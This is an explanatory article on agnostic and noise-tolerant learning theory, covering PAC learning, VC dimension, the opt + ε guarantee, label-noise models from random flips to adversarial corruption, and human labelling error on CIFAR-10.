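# Agnostic and noise-tolerant learning: what an error guarantee of opt + ε promises and what it costs

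## Background: learning a rule from labelled examples

Agnostic learning and noise-tolerant learning are parts of computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing time a program needs to learn a rule from examples. Both deal with data in which some labels are wrong. In noise-tolerant learning, the errors follow a known pattern, such as random flips, and the program has to recover the underlying rule. Agnostic learning assumes nothing about where the labels come from, and the program only has to do nearly as well as the best rule in a class fixed in advance. If opt is the error of that best rule, the program's error must be at most opt + ε, where ε is a small margin the user chooses. Both subjects grew out of a simpler model in which every label is correct, and took most of their vocabulary and their first algorithms from it.

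### The PAC model

A spam filter might describe each message by N numbers, such as how often each of N words occurs. This list is the input x. The label y is +1 for spam and −1 for everything else, and an example is a pair (x, y). Inputs are drawn independently from a fixed probability distribution D, the input distribution, which the learner (the algorithm that receives the examples) does not know. The learner does know the concept class C, a set of candidate rules that each assign a label to every possible input. After n examples, it outputs its own rule, the hypothesis h.

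Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) supplied the standard for judging h, now called probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. One rule f in C, the target, labels every example. The error of h is the probability that h and f disagree on a fresh input:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

A PAC learner for C takes two small numbers, an accuracy parameter ε and a confidence parameter δ. For every distribution D and every target f in C, it must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis with error at most ε.

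Neither ε nor δ can be zero in general. An input that turns up once in a million draws will probably be missing from a sample of a thousand, so h may be wrong on it, and an unlucky sample might consist of near-copies of a single message. δ is easier to reduce than ε. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes the usual method, which is to run a moderately reliable learner several times on fresh samples, test the resulting hypotheses on a few more examples, and keep the best. The number of runs grows only in proportion to log(1/δ).

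Later theory builds on the definition above, which differs from Valiant's own. His learner received only positive examples, though it could also query an oracle, which might be a human expert, about inputs of its choice. Its hypothesis could reject some positive inputs but could never accept a negative one, and a single parameter served as both ε and δ.

The assumption that f belongs to C needs some defence, because the designer of a spam filter, for example, has no guarantee that a simple rule separates spam from the rest. Labels can be highly predictable from the inputs even when no rule in C fits all of them. Servedio points out that the data must contain some regularity, since no learner could predict the next label if a fresh coin toss decided each one, but this is a much weaker condition than f belonging to C.

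The PAC model, by contrast, assumes almost nothing about the inputs. A distribution-free learner must succeed for every D, while a distribution-specific learner must succeed only for a stated D, such as uniformly random bits or the Gaussian distribution. Kulkarni's *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (1989) traces the distribution-specific variant to work by Benedek and Itai. Distribution-specific learners can be much faster. For rules that are an OR of polynomially many ANDs of N bits, the fastest distribution-free algorithm in Servedio's survey takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of N. When the inputs are uniform, a learner can run in time N^O(log(N/ε)), because an AND of many bits is almost never true and the learner can ignore it.

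### Halfspaces and parities

Two concept classes show most of what can happen. A halfspace labels an input by which side of a hyperplane it lies on. It has a weight wᵢ for each coordinate and a threshold t, and it outputs +1 when

w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N ≥ t

and −1 otherwise. A spam filter that gives points for suspicious words and rejects any message above a certain score is a halfspace.

With clean labels, a linear threshold rule can be learned by solving linear inequalities in the weights and the threshold. Each example gives one inequality. For instance, the input (−2.2, 1.4, 6) with label +1 gives −2.2w₁ + 1.4w₂ + 6w₃ − t ≥ 0. To keep every point strictly off the boundary, we can require y(w·x − t) ≥ 1, where y is the label, because multiplying the weights and the threshold by the same positive number leaves the rule unchanged. Linear programming algorithms can find values that satisfy all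 the inequalities in polynomial time. For example, if the one-dimensional inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 have labels −, −, + and +, then w = 2 and t = 5 satisfy all four constraints, and the learned rule labels an input positive when it is at least 2.5.

A parity function works on bits. It picks out a subset of the N coordinates and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. If sᵢ is 1 for the chosen coordinates and 0 for the others, then

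f(x) = s₁x₁ + … + s_N x_N (mod 2),

so each example is a linear equation in the unknown bits sᵢ. Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method of adding equations together until the unknowns separate, solves the system in polynomial time. Take N = 3 and let the target be x₁ + x₃. The examples 100 → 1, 110 → 1 and 011 → 1 give

s₁ = 1, s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1.

Adding the first equation to the second gives s₂ = 0, and adding that result to the third gives s₃ = 1, which recovers the target.

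### How many examples are enough

Both algorithms return a member of C that makes no mistakes on the sample. They are cases of empirical risk minimization (ERM), which outputs a member of the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. When a rule in C has supplied all the labels, this minimum number of mistakes is zero.

For a finite class, a short argument shows why agreement with the sample is worth anything. A rule with error above ε agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). Adding this up over all the rules in C, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |C|e^(−εn), and this falls to δ once

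n = (ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

There are 2^N parities, so for N = 100 and ε = δ = 0.01 about 7,400 examples are enough, whatever the input distribution. The bound covers only the number of examples, not the time needed to find a rule that fits them. Servedio observes that it also applies to the class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. A polynomial number of examples is therefore enough for that class, but finding a circuit that fits them may be computationally infeasible. With noisy labels, the gap between the number of examples needed and the computing time needed is much wider.

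The argument fails for halfspaces because there are infinitely many of them. The relevant quantity is instead the number of different labellings the class can produce. A class shatters a set of points if its members can produce every possible labelling of those points, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Intervals on the line, which label the points inside them positive, have d = 2. They can label any two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. Halfspaces in the plane have d = 3. A line can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but some labelling of any four points is impossible. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no halfspace can give it the opposite label to theirs. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no halfspace can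 label the ends of one diagonal positive and the ends of the other negative. Halfspaces in N dimensions have d = N + 1, and parities on N bits have d = N.

Blumer and three co-authors established how much rests on this one number. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) they proved that a class is distribution-free learnable essentially when its VC dimension is finite. With clean labels the number of examples needed is of order d/ε, or more exactly

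(d + log(1/δ))/ε

up to a constant factor. The lower half of that statement came early, with Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*. The upper half took until Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*. For a sense of scale, the explicit lower bounds that Hanneke collects mean that no algorithm can learn halfspaces in 100 dimensions with ε = δ = 0.01 from fewer than 456 examples.

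The delay had to do with the form of the output. A proper learner outputs a member of C, whereas an improper one may output any rule that can be evaluated quickly enough. ERM is proper, and its general guarantee has an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) explain in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* that for some classes no proper learner can remove that factor. Hanneke's algorithm removes the factor by taking a majority vote among many rules from C trained on overlapping parts of the sample. The resulting rule may lie outside C; for example, a majority of halfspaces is usually not a halfspace.

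*Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) shows that a much simpler vote is enough. The learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, fits one consistent rule to each, and takes the majority vote of the three rules. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the rules err, and the paper proves that these overlaps are small enough to give the optimal order of growth. However, the constant in the theorem is ten million, so for halfspaces in 100 dimensions the error bound drops below 1 only after about a billion examples.

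Halfspaces don't need a vote. Bousquet and colleagues proved that, with clean labels, the support vector machine is proper, runs efficiently and reaches the optimal order N/ε. This standard algorithm picks the separating hyperplane farthest from the nearest data points.

### One wrong label

Return to the four points on the line and suppose that the label of the last one is wrong, so that the learner receives −, −, +, −. Three of the constraints are now

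2w − t ≤ −1, 3w − t ≥ 1, 4w − t ≤ −1.

Adding the first and third inequalities and halving gives 3w − t ≤ −1, which contradicts the second. The linear program is therefore infeasible, and the solver returns no halfspace, even though three of the four labels are right. If the wrong label had been on input 3 instead, the labels would have been −, −, −, +. Some halfspace would still have fitted them, and the solver would have returned a threshold in the wrong place without any warning. But in a large sample, most points are surrounded by others with the same label, and a single wrong label there makes the program infeasible. *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals*, a 2024 paper, calls the reduction to linear programming "quite fragile" for this reason.

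A wrong label does more damage when the target is a parity. If the label of 110 in the earlier example is changed from 1 to 0, elimination still gives s₁ = 1 but now gives s₂ = 1. Substituting these values into the third equation, whose label was correct, gives s₃ = 0, so the output is x₁ + x₂ instead of the target x₁ + x₃. One wrong label makes two of the three unknowns wrong because elimination adds equations together, which carries an error into every sum that contains it. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman identify these sums as the point where the method breaks down.

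The wrong parity is also not approximately right. It disagrees with the target whenever x₂ + x₃ is odd, which happens on four of the eight possible inputs. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so on uniformly random bits the learner's parity predicts no better than a coin flip. Whenever N independent equations determine the answer, a single wrong label always produces a wrong parity. Further examples can expose the mistake, since 001 → 1 contradicts s₃ = 0, but the system then has no solution for elimination to find.

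A single wrong label is easy to repair by flipping each label in turn, rerunning the algorithm, and testing each result on fresh data. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) builds a noise-tolerant algorithm on this kind of guessing. But the number of guesses grows very quickly when a fixed fraction of the labels is wrong. With 100 examples and 10 errors, there are about 17 trillion possible sets of wrong labels.

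ERM is still well defined here, because some member of the class makes the fewest mistakes, even if neither linear programming nor Gaussian elimination will find it. On the labels −, −, +, −, the original rule, "positive from 2.5 upwards", makes one mistake, and so does the halfspace that labels everything negative, so ERM could return either. If we knew that a halfspace had produced the labels and that a few had then been flipped at random, we could reasonably ask for more data and expect the learner to find that halfspace. Without that knowledge, we could not be sure that there was a halfspace to find, and would first have to decide what the learner should achieve.

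## Why compare a learner with the best hypothesis in its class

Agnostic learning compares a learner with the best member of the concept class C, largely because the alternatives are unachievable. When the labels are arbitrary, no algorithm can guarantee a fixed error such as 1%, or an error close to that of the best rule of any kind.

### The agnostic guarantee

In the PAC model, a distribution D generates the inputs and a target f labels them. The agnostic model replaces both with a joint distribution P over pairs (x, y), so the same input may carry the label +1 on one draw and −1 on the next. Since there may be no target to compare h with, its error is now the observed error, the probability that h disagrees with the label as received:

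err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P.

Let opt be the smallest observed error of any member of C, or the limit that members approach if none attains it. An algorithm learns C agnostically if there is a sample size n(ε, δ) such that, for every joint distribution P and all small positive ε and δ, it draws n(ε, δ) independent examples from P and, with probability at least 1 − δ, outputs a hypothesis h with

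err(h) ≤ opt + ε.

*Agnostic Learning* (Kanade, 2017) states the definition in essentially this form. The sample size may depend on the class but not on P, so a user can decide how much data to collect without knowing anything about its source. The value of opt depends on P, and the learner does not know this value in advance. The learner may output a hypothesis outside C. An efficient agnostic learner must also run in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the input.

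Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1992) introduced the model in a conference paper, *Toward efficient agnostic learning*, and published the full version under the same title in 1994 (Kearns, Schapire and Sellie, 1994). They started from David Haussler's 1992 work, which recast PAC learning as a problem in statistical decision theory. Haussler focused on the number of examples, while they focused almost entirely on computing time. They say their only change to Haussler's model was to add a "touchstone class" as the standard of comparison. They needed one because, without restrictions on the source of the labels, closeness to a target "may be impossible or undefined". Because the touchstone class is separate from the class of possible outputs, a learner can also compete with simple rules while outputting more complicated ones.

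Kearns and colleagues recall that the word "agnostic" came up in a discussion between Kearns, Schapire, Sally Goldman and Ron Rivest. It refers to the designer, who may know nothing beforehand about the target. The special case they named the agnostic PAC model still had a target, which could be any Boolean function. The definition above also covers labels that are random even when the input is known.

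### Why not a fixed error?

Let p(x) be the probability that input x carries the label +1. Any prediction on x is wrong with probability at least min(p(x), 1 − p(x)). The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the more probable label, achieves this minimum on every input. Its observed error, the average of min(p(x), 1 − p(x)) over the inputs, is called the Bayes error, and no rule can have a smaller observed error.

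If a fair coin decides every label, the Bayes error is 1/2. Less extreme cases are common. Kearns and Schapire, in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, give the example of weather prediction, where the measurements don't fully determine the outcome. If it rains on 70% of the days with a certain set of readings, a forecaster who sees only those readings will be wrong on at least 30% of such days. More data and faster computers would not help. Demanding 1% error, or any other fixed error below 1/2, is therefore making an assumption about P.

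### Why not the best possible rule?

The designer could instead ask for an error of at most the Bayes error plus ε. A rule that good always exists, but any number of examples fixed in advance may be too few for a learner to find it.

For any learner that uses n examples, there is a distribution on which its expected error is at least 1/4, even though a perfect rule exists. To construct one, choose 2n inputs, make them all equally likely, and fix each input's label permanently with a fair coin toss. The labels now follow a function f, so the Bayes error is 0. The learner sees at most n of the inputs, and because the coin tosses were independent, its sample contains no information about the labels of the rest. Its hypothesis is therefore wrong with probability 1/2 on each unseen input. Since at least half the inputs are unseen, its error averaged over the coin tosses and the samples is at least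 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. At least one particular labelling must then give an expected error of at least 1/4.

An expected error of at least 1/4 also rules out a guarantee that holds with high probability. Let q be the probability that the learner's error is at least 1/8. Since the error never exceeds 1, the expected error is at most q + (1 − q)/8, which can reach 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7. So n examples are not enough for ε below 1/8 and δ below 1/7, however large n is.

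The learner does worse with more inputs. If there are M equally likely inputs, the sample misses any given one with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, so the expected error is at least half of that. For a million examples and a hundred million inputs, the bound is 0.495, just below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Hirata (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of the theorem in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*.

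In the proof, the bad distribution depends on the sample size n, so a learner can still approach the Bayes error on each fixed distribution as n grows. The k-nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the majority label among the k examples closest to the new input, does this. Stone proved that its error converges to the Bayes error for every distribution, as long as k grows with n but k/n shrinks to zero, as Devroye (1988) recounts in *Automatic Pattern Recognition*.

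However, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. In *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, Devroye (1982) proved that for any learning rule and any sequence of positive numbers that tends to zero, there is a fixed distribution on which the rule's error exceeds the Bayes error by more than the corresponding term at infinitely many sample sizes. The sequence could be 1/ln(ln n), which is still about 0.33 when n is a billion. A user of such a rule knows that it will eventually do well, but cannot calculate how many examples that will take.

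### Competing with a class fixed in advance

Replacing the Bayes classifier with the best member of C helps only if C is limited. If C shatters some set of 2n inputs, it contains every labelling used in the no-free-lunch proof, so opt is 0 and a learner with n examples still fails. If C has infinite VC dimension, this happens for every n. *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (Devroye and Lugosi, 1995) points out that no useful distribution-free guarantee then exists, even relative to the best hypothesis in C.

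If the VC dimension d is finite, ERM achieves opt + ε. Write e(h) for the fraction of the sample that h gets wrong. Kanade gives a sample size, roughly proportional to d/ε², at which e(c) is within ε/2 of err(c) for every c in C at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Let c* be the best member of C and let h be the output of ERM. Then

err(h) ≤ e(h) + ε/2 ≤ e(c*) + ε/2 ≤ err(c*) + ε = opt + ε.

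The first and third steps hold because sample error is close to observed error. The second holds because h makes the fewest mistakes on the sample, and so no more than c*. The argument requires the examples to be independent but needs no other assumption about P.

The designer has to choose C before looking at the data, because a class chosen afterwards could always include a rule that memorises the sample. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of predicting whether a papaya is tasty from its colour and softness. The memorising rule repeats the recorded verdict for any papaya that exactly matches one in the sample and calls all others not tasty. It makes no mistakes on the sample, but half of all papayas in the example are tasty, so it is wrong half the time on new ones.

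Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) ask how a theory of learning is possible if the no-free-lunch theorems leave every algorithm without justification. They answer that many standard algorithms, including ERM, need a hypothesis class as input as well as data. The theory can justify such an algorithm relative to whatever class the user supplies, but the user needs other grounds for choosing that class.

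### Approximation error and estimation error

The gap between a hypothesis and the Bayes classifier has two parts:

err(h) − Bayes error = (opt − Bayes error) + (err(h) − opt).

The first part is the approximation error, which depends on the class and the distribution and cannot be reduced by more data. The second is the estimation error, which the agnostic guarantee keeps below ε. Devroye drew this distinction in his 1988 paper and described the choice of class as a compromise. A rich class can come close to the Bayes classifier, but one that is too rich can fit any data.

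Suppose a spam filter records whether each of 100 words occurs in a message, and each word occurs in half of all messages, independently of the others. A message tends to be spam if it contains exactly one of two particular words. The label follows this rule 90% of the time and is the opposite in the other 10%, so the Bayes error is 0.1. For any fixed choice of the other 98 words, the four combinations of the two special words form a square whose opposite corners have the same label. No halfspace can get all four corners right, but some halfspace gets three. The best halfspace therefore disagrees with the rule on a quarter of all messages, and its observed error is

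0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3.

The approximation error is 0.2. To remove it, the designer can code each word as +1 or −1 and add a coordinate for the product of each pair of words. The product for the two special words is −1 exactly when one of them occurs without the other, so a halfspace over the enlarged input can express the rule, and opt falls to 0.1. But the 4,950 new coordinates raise the VC dimension from 101 to 5,051, so the learner needs about 50 times as many examples for the same ε.

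Which class is better depends on the amount of data. If we ignore the constant factor and take the estimation error to be √(d/n), then with 20,000 examples the bound on the observed error is about 0.37 for the smaller class and 0.60 for the larger one. The larger class's bound is therefore worse than random guessing. The two bounds are equal at about 93,000 examples. With a million examples, they are 0.31 and 0.17, so the larger class is clearly preferable.

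The designer doesn't have to guess which class will do better. Devroye analysed a method that trains several candidate rules, possibly from different classes, on one part of the data and then picks the one with the fewest mistakes on a separate test sample. For 20 candidates and 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average differs from its expected value, gives a 99% chance that the selected rule's error rate is within about 0.041 of the best candidate's. The designer still has to list the candidate classes beforehand, but can include both small and large ones.

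### When the best member is poor

If opt is 0.4 and ε is 0.05, a hypothesis that is wrong 45% of the time satisfies the guarantee, though it is little better than random guessing and most users wouldn't consider the learning successful.

If the Bayes error is also 0.4, no rule could do better. If it is much lower, the class is too limited, and the designer should try a richer one. The learner can detect a high opt from the sample, because the argument for ERM also shows that the hypothesis's error on the sample is within ε/2 of opt.

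A sample cannot always show whether a high opt is due to noise or to a poor choice of class. Suppose that 1,000 examples are drawn from a hundred million equally likely inputs. With probability about 99.5%, no input occurs twice. In that case, labels from a randomly chosen but fixed function look exactly like fresh coin flips, although the Bayes error is 0 for the function and 1/2 for the coin flips.

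### When the best member fails a small group

A low opt can hide a different problem. Suppose that 5% of messages are in a second language, and that the best halfspace is wrong on 2% of the other messages but on half of these. Its overall error is only

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.044,

even though the filter is useless to the minority. The margin ε can make things worse, because nothing in the guarantee spreads the excess error evenly. With ε = 0.01, all of it could fall on the 5%, where it would raise the error by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, from 50% to 70%.

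Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, raised this objection for subpopulations such as protected demographic groups and answered it with a stronger benchmark. The designer lists the groups in advance, and the learner must output a single predictor whose error on each group is close to the lowest error that any hypothesis in the class achieves on that group. The number of examples their algorithm needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups.

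If the groups do not overlap, the learner can train a separate rule for each. If they do overlap, one input may belong to two groups whose best rules disagree about it. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* (2024) points out that the class may contain no single member that does well on every group, so the learner may have to be improper. When the measure is the probability of a mistake, a suitable predictor always exists, because the Bayes classifier does at least as well on every group as any member of the class. The stronger benchmark is still relative, so if every halfspace fails on messages in the second language, the learner may fail on them too, and the remedy is again a richer class.

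### When the best member is perfect

If a member of C supplies every label, then opt = 0 and the guarantee becomes err(h) ≤ ε. As Kanade notes, this is the PAC model, so every agnostic learner for C is also a PAC learner for C.

ERM works with arbitrary labels, but it needs less data when the labels are clean, even if the user doesn't know that they are. On clean labels it finds a rule with no mistakes on the sample, so the clean-label bound for ERM applies, which is larger than d/ε by at most a factor of log(1/ε). The general bound grows like d/ε², which is larger than d/ε by a factor of about 100 at ε = 0.01. A user who has to fix the sample size without knowing opt must plan for the general bound.

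### Why opt has a coefficient of 1

A guarantee of 2·opt + ε can be much weaker than one of opt + ε. Once opt reaches 1/4, a coin flip satisfies it. In *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006) proved a bound of 8·opt + ε for an earlier algorithm on uniformly random bits, and a coin flip satisfies that bound once opt reaches 1/16. A larger coefficient also limits what more data can achieve. As ε shrinks, opt + ε approaches the error of the best rule in the class, but a guarantee of 8·opt + ε allows the error to stay at eight times that level however large the sample.

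The coefficient matters most when opt is just below 1/2, where the guarantee looked weakest. Kearns and colleagues showed that even a tiny advantage over guessing can be valuable there. Suppose the target is an OR of s ANDs and is true on half of all inputs. At least one of the ANDs is true on at least 1/(2s) of the inputs, and it is never true when the target is false, so predicting with that AND alone gives error at most 1/2 − 1/(2s). Kanade gives a bound that holds however often the target is true: some AND has error at most 1/2 − 1/(10s). An agnostic learner for ANDs with ε = 1/(20s) then outputs a hypothesis with error at most 1/2 − 1/(20s).

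This is enough for boosting, which runs a learner many times, each time giving more weight to the examples that earlier hypotheses got wrong, then combines the hypotheses by a vote. Boosting turns the small advantage into an error as close to zero as the user likes. It works here because, for every distribution of inputs, including the reweighted ones, some AND beats guessing. It could not remove errors due to random labels.

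The argument fails if the coefficient on opt is even slightly above 1. For s = 50, the bound on opt is 0.498. With a coefficient of 1 and ε = 0.001, the learner's error is at most 0.499, which is low enough for boosting to work. With a coefficient of 1.01, the bound is above 0.5 before ε is even added, so the learner might do no better than guessing. The argument also suggests that the exact guarantee is computationally hard to achieve, because an efficient agnostic learner for single ANDs would give an efficient PAC learner for ORs of polynomially many ANDs. Even the fastest distribution-free algorithm for that class in Servedio's survey does not run in polynomial time.

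## Assumptions about wrong labels, from random flips to no assumption

A designer who knows something about how the wrong labels arise may be able to get a stronger guarantee than the agnostic one, or to get the agnostic guarantee with less data or computation. Learning theory's four standard assumptions about wrong labels, from most to least restrictive, are random flips, bounded noise, Tsybakov noise and arbitrary labels.

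The first three start from a target f in the concept class C and restrict how often the label differs from f(x). Write

η(x) = Pr[y ≠ f(x), given x]

for the flip probability at input x. One example will do for all four assumptions. The inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, C consists of the halfspaces on the line, and the target labels x positive when x is at least 0.5.

### Random flips

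Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, considered a teacher who makes independent random errors. The process draws a correct example (x, f(x)) and then flips its label with a fixed probability η below 1/2:

y = f(x) with probability 1 − η, and y = −f(x) with probability η.

So η(x) = η at every input. The flips are independent, so an input that appears twice may get two different labels. The target's observed error is η. No rule can do better, because any prediction at any input is wrong with probability at least η, so opt = η. If the teacher in the example flips 20% of the labels on both sides of the threshold, opt is 0.2.

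η must be below 1/2 because at η = 1/2 the labels contain no information about f, and above 1/2 the opposite of f predicts them better than f does.

### Bounded noise

A single flip rate is hard to defend when people supply the labels. As Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, human experts may find some inputs harder to label than others. Bounded noise, also known as Massart noise, lets the rate vary and requires only that

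η(x) ≤ η < 1/2 for every x.

Here η is an upper bound, and the learner does not know the function η(x). Random flips are the special case in which η(x) equals η everywhere. The target's observed error is now the average flip probability, and since η(x) is below 1/2, no other prediction does better at any input. Therefore

opt = E[η(x)] ≤ η.

If the teacher never errs below 0.5 but flips 20% of the labels above it, then η is 0.2 and opt is 0.1. The two numbers can be much further apart. With a flip probability of 0.4 on 1% of the inputs and no errors elsewhere, η is 0.4 and opt is 0.004.

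This form of the definition comes from Massart and Nédélec (2006), who also allowed η = 1/2. According to Diakonikolas and Kane's *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020), Sloan and Rivest had defined an equivalent model in the 1980s, and Vapnik had defined a very similar one even earlier.

### Tsybakov noise

Bounded noise rules out an ordinary situation, in which labels become gradually less certain as inputs approach the boundary. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of logistic regression. Each input has a score s = w·x + b, and its label is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The flip probability is about 0.45 at a score of 0.2 and exactly 1/2 at 0. Bounded noise therefore requires a gap around zero with practically no scores.

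Mammen and Tsybakov proposed a weaker condition in 1999, and Tsybakov refined it in 2004. Flip probabilities may come arbitrarily close to 1/2, but only on a limited share of the inputs. In one common form, the condition is

Pr[η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t above 0 and up to 1/2,

where A is a positive constant and α lies between 0 and 1. As t shrinks, so does the right-hand side, so inputs whose labels are almost coin flips must be rare. Inputs with a flip probability of 1/2 or more must have probability zero. The argument for bounded noise then applies again, and opt = E[η(x)].

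In the example, suppose the probability of a positive label at x is x. The flip probability is then 1/2 − |x − 1/2|, which rises from 0 at either end to 1/2 at the threshold. It is at least 1/2 − t only for inputs within t of the threshold, which have total probability 2t. The condition therefore holds with α = 1/2 and A = 2, and opt is 1/4.

A smaller α allows a wider band of uncertain labels. For example, if the flip probability is 1/2 − 2(x − 1/2)², which is flatter near the threshold, the probability in the condition becomes √(2t), so α = 1/3 and A = √2. About 32% of inputs then have a flip probability of at least 0.45, compared with 10% before, and opt rises to 1/3.

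Bounded noise satisfies Tsybakov's condition for every α, provided A is large enough. For t below 1/2 − η, no input has a flip probability as high as 1/2 − t, so the left-hand side is zero. For all other t, the left-hand side is at most 1, and choosing A = (1/2 − η)^(−α/(1−α)) makes the right-hand side at least 1.

### The target as the best possible predictor

Under all three assumptions, f is the Bayes classifier, meaning that it predicts the label at least as well as any other rule at every input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Since f belongs to C, the approximation error is zero, and a learner that achieves opt + ε does nearly as well as the best rule of any kind.

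If the designer could ask for fresh labels on the same input, the majority label would eventually settle on f(x). With a flip probability of 0.2, the majority of three labels is wrong about 10% of the time, and the majority of nine about 2%. Under Tsybakov noise, the number of labels needed grows without limit as inputs approach the threshold, but a finite number is enough for almost every input.

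Whether data satisfy one of these assumptions depends on the class as well as the labels. In the earlier spam filter example, the labels follow a two-word rule 90% of the time. For halfspaces over the enlarged input, the exceptions are random flips with η = 0.1. The same labeled messages satisfy none of the three assumptions for halfspaces over the original 100 words, because that class does not contain the Bayes classifier.

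### Arbitrary labels

The agnostic model drops both the target and the limits on flip probabilities, so opt can take any value that the class permits. For halfspaces, opt can be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, since either "always positive" or "always negative" is right at least half the time. Each of the other three assumptions allows only some of the distributions that the agnostic model covers. Hanneke and colleagues treat the agnostic model as the extreme case of Tsybakov noise. At α = 0 the exponent is zero, so the Tsybakov condition excludes nothing, and the agnostic model also drops the requirement that the Bayes classifier belongs to C.

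Suppose the teacher in the example mislabels every input between 0.7 and 0.8 and labels all others correctly. Asking again does not help, because the teacher will give the same wrong labels. From left to right, the labels are negative, positive, negative and positive, and no halfspace fits that pattern. The original threshold of 0.5 disagrees with the labels only between 0.7 and 0.8, so its observed error is 0.1. Moving the threshold to 0.8 would match the labels in that interval but disagree with them between 0.5 and 0.7, so opt is 0.1.

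Opt was also 0.1 in the one-sided case of bounded noise, but the Bayes error there was 0.1 too, so no rule could have done better. In this case the label is a fixed function of x, so the Bayes error is zero. If the class included rules that change sign three times, one of them would reproduce the teacher's mistake and opt would also be zero.

The original rule may no longer be the best in the class. If the mislabelled interval runs from 0.55 to 0.7, the threshold 0.5 has an observed error of 0.15, while the threshold 0.7 is wrong only between 0.5 and 0.55 and has an error of 0.05. A learner that comes close to opt will therefore move away from the original rule, and it cannot detect this from the data.

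### An adversary who controls a random share of the labels

Sloan's version of bounded noise, from 1988, has an adversary in it. After each correct example, a biased coin gives the adversary control of the label with probability η, and the adversary may then flip the label or leave it alone. If the adversary flips the labels under its control at x with probability q(x), the overall flip probability is

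η(x) = η·q(x).

With a suitable q, this can be any function between 0 and η, which is why Diakonikolas and Kane call the two models equivalent. For example, the one-sided teacher is an adversary who controls a random 20% of the labels and flips only the labels of points above 0.5.

Sloan called this "malicious misclassification noise". The name is a little odd, as Diochnos remarks, because the learner generally faces fewer wrong labels than under random flips at the same η. The most the adversary can do is flip every label it controls, which would be the same as random flips.

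The equivalence assumes that the adversary's decision depends only on x. In Diochnos's definition, the decision may also depend on earlier examples, so the examples are no longer independent. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) considers an adversary who sees all the inputs and the outcome of every coin flip before choosing any label.

Even an adversary with this extra knowledge cannot mislead ERM when the class is finite and the sample is large enough. Sloan's argument, as Diochnos presents it, starts with a sample in which every label the coin assigned to the adversary is flipped. These flips are random, so with enough data the target makes fewer mistakes on the sample than any rule that often disagrees with it. The adversary can only restore some of the flipped labels. Each restoration removes one of the target's mistakes and at most one of any other rule's, so the target still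 makes fewer mistakes than the rules that often disagree with it.

An adversary who can choose which labels to change is far more dangerous than one who controls a random subset. In the example with an interval from 0.7 to 0.8, the wrong labels make up 10% of the total. An adversary who controlled a random 10% of the labels could have changed only about a tenth of those in the interval, so the majority there would have stayed correct. With a free choice of which 10% to change, the adversary can change every label in the interval. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the agnostic model as an adversary who may alter any η fraction of the labels.

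Diochnos calculates how few labels such an adversary must flip to make ERM fail. The class consists of functions of N bits that depend only on how many of the bits are 1. ERM for this class groups the examples by that count and gives each group its majority label. To make the output wrong on a tenth of all inputs, the adversary picks groups that together contain slightly more than a tenth of the examples and flips just over half the labels in each. When N is large, each group is small, and the adversary needs to flip only a little more than 5% of all labels. Under Sloan's model, given enough examples, every group would still have a correct majority even if the adversary controlled 40% of the labels.

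The same distinction matters when the adversary can change inputs as well as labels. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples (malicious noise) with one who chooses the subset (nasty noise).

### Which assumption fits human labels

To find out how people mislabel data, researchers compare people's labels with more trusted labels for the same inputs. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of very small pictures in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Three workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each image independently, and the researchers treated the dataset's official labels as correct. The three sets of labels had error rates of 17.23%, 18.12% and 17.64%. A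 majority vote, with ties broken at random, reduced the rate to 9.03%.

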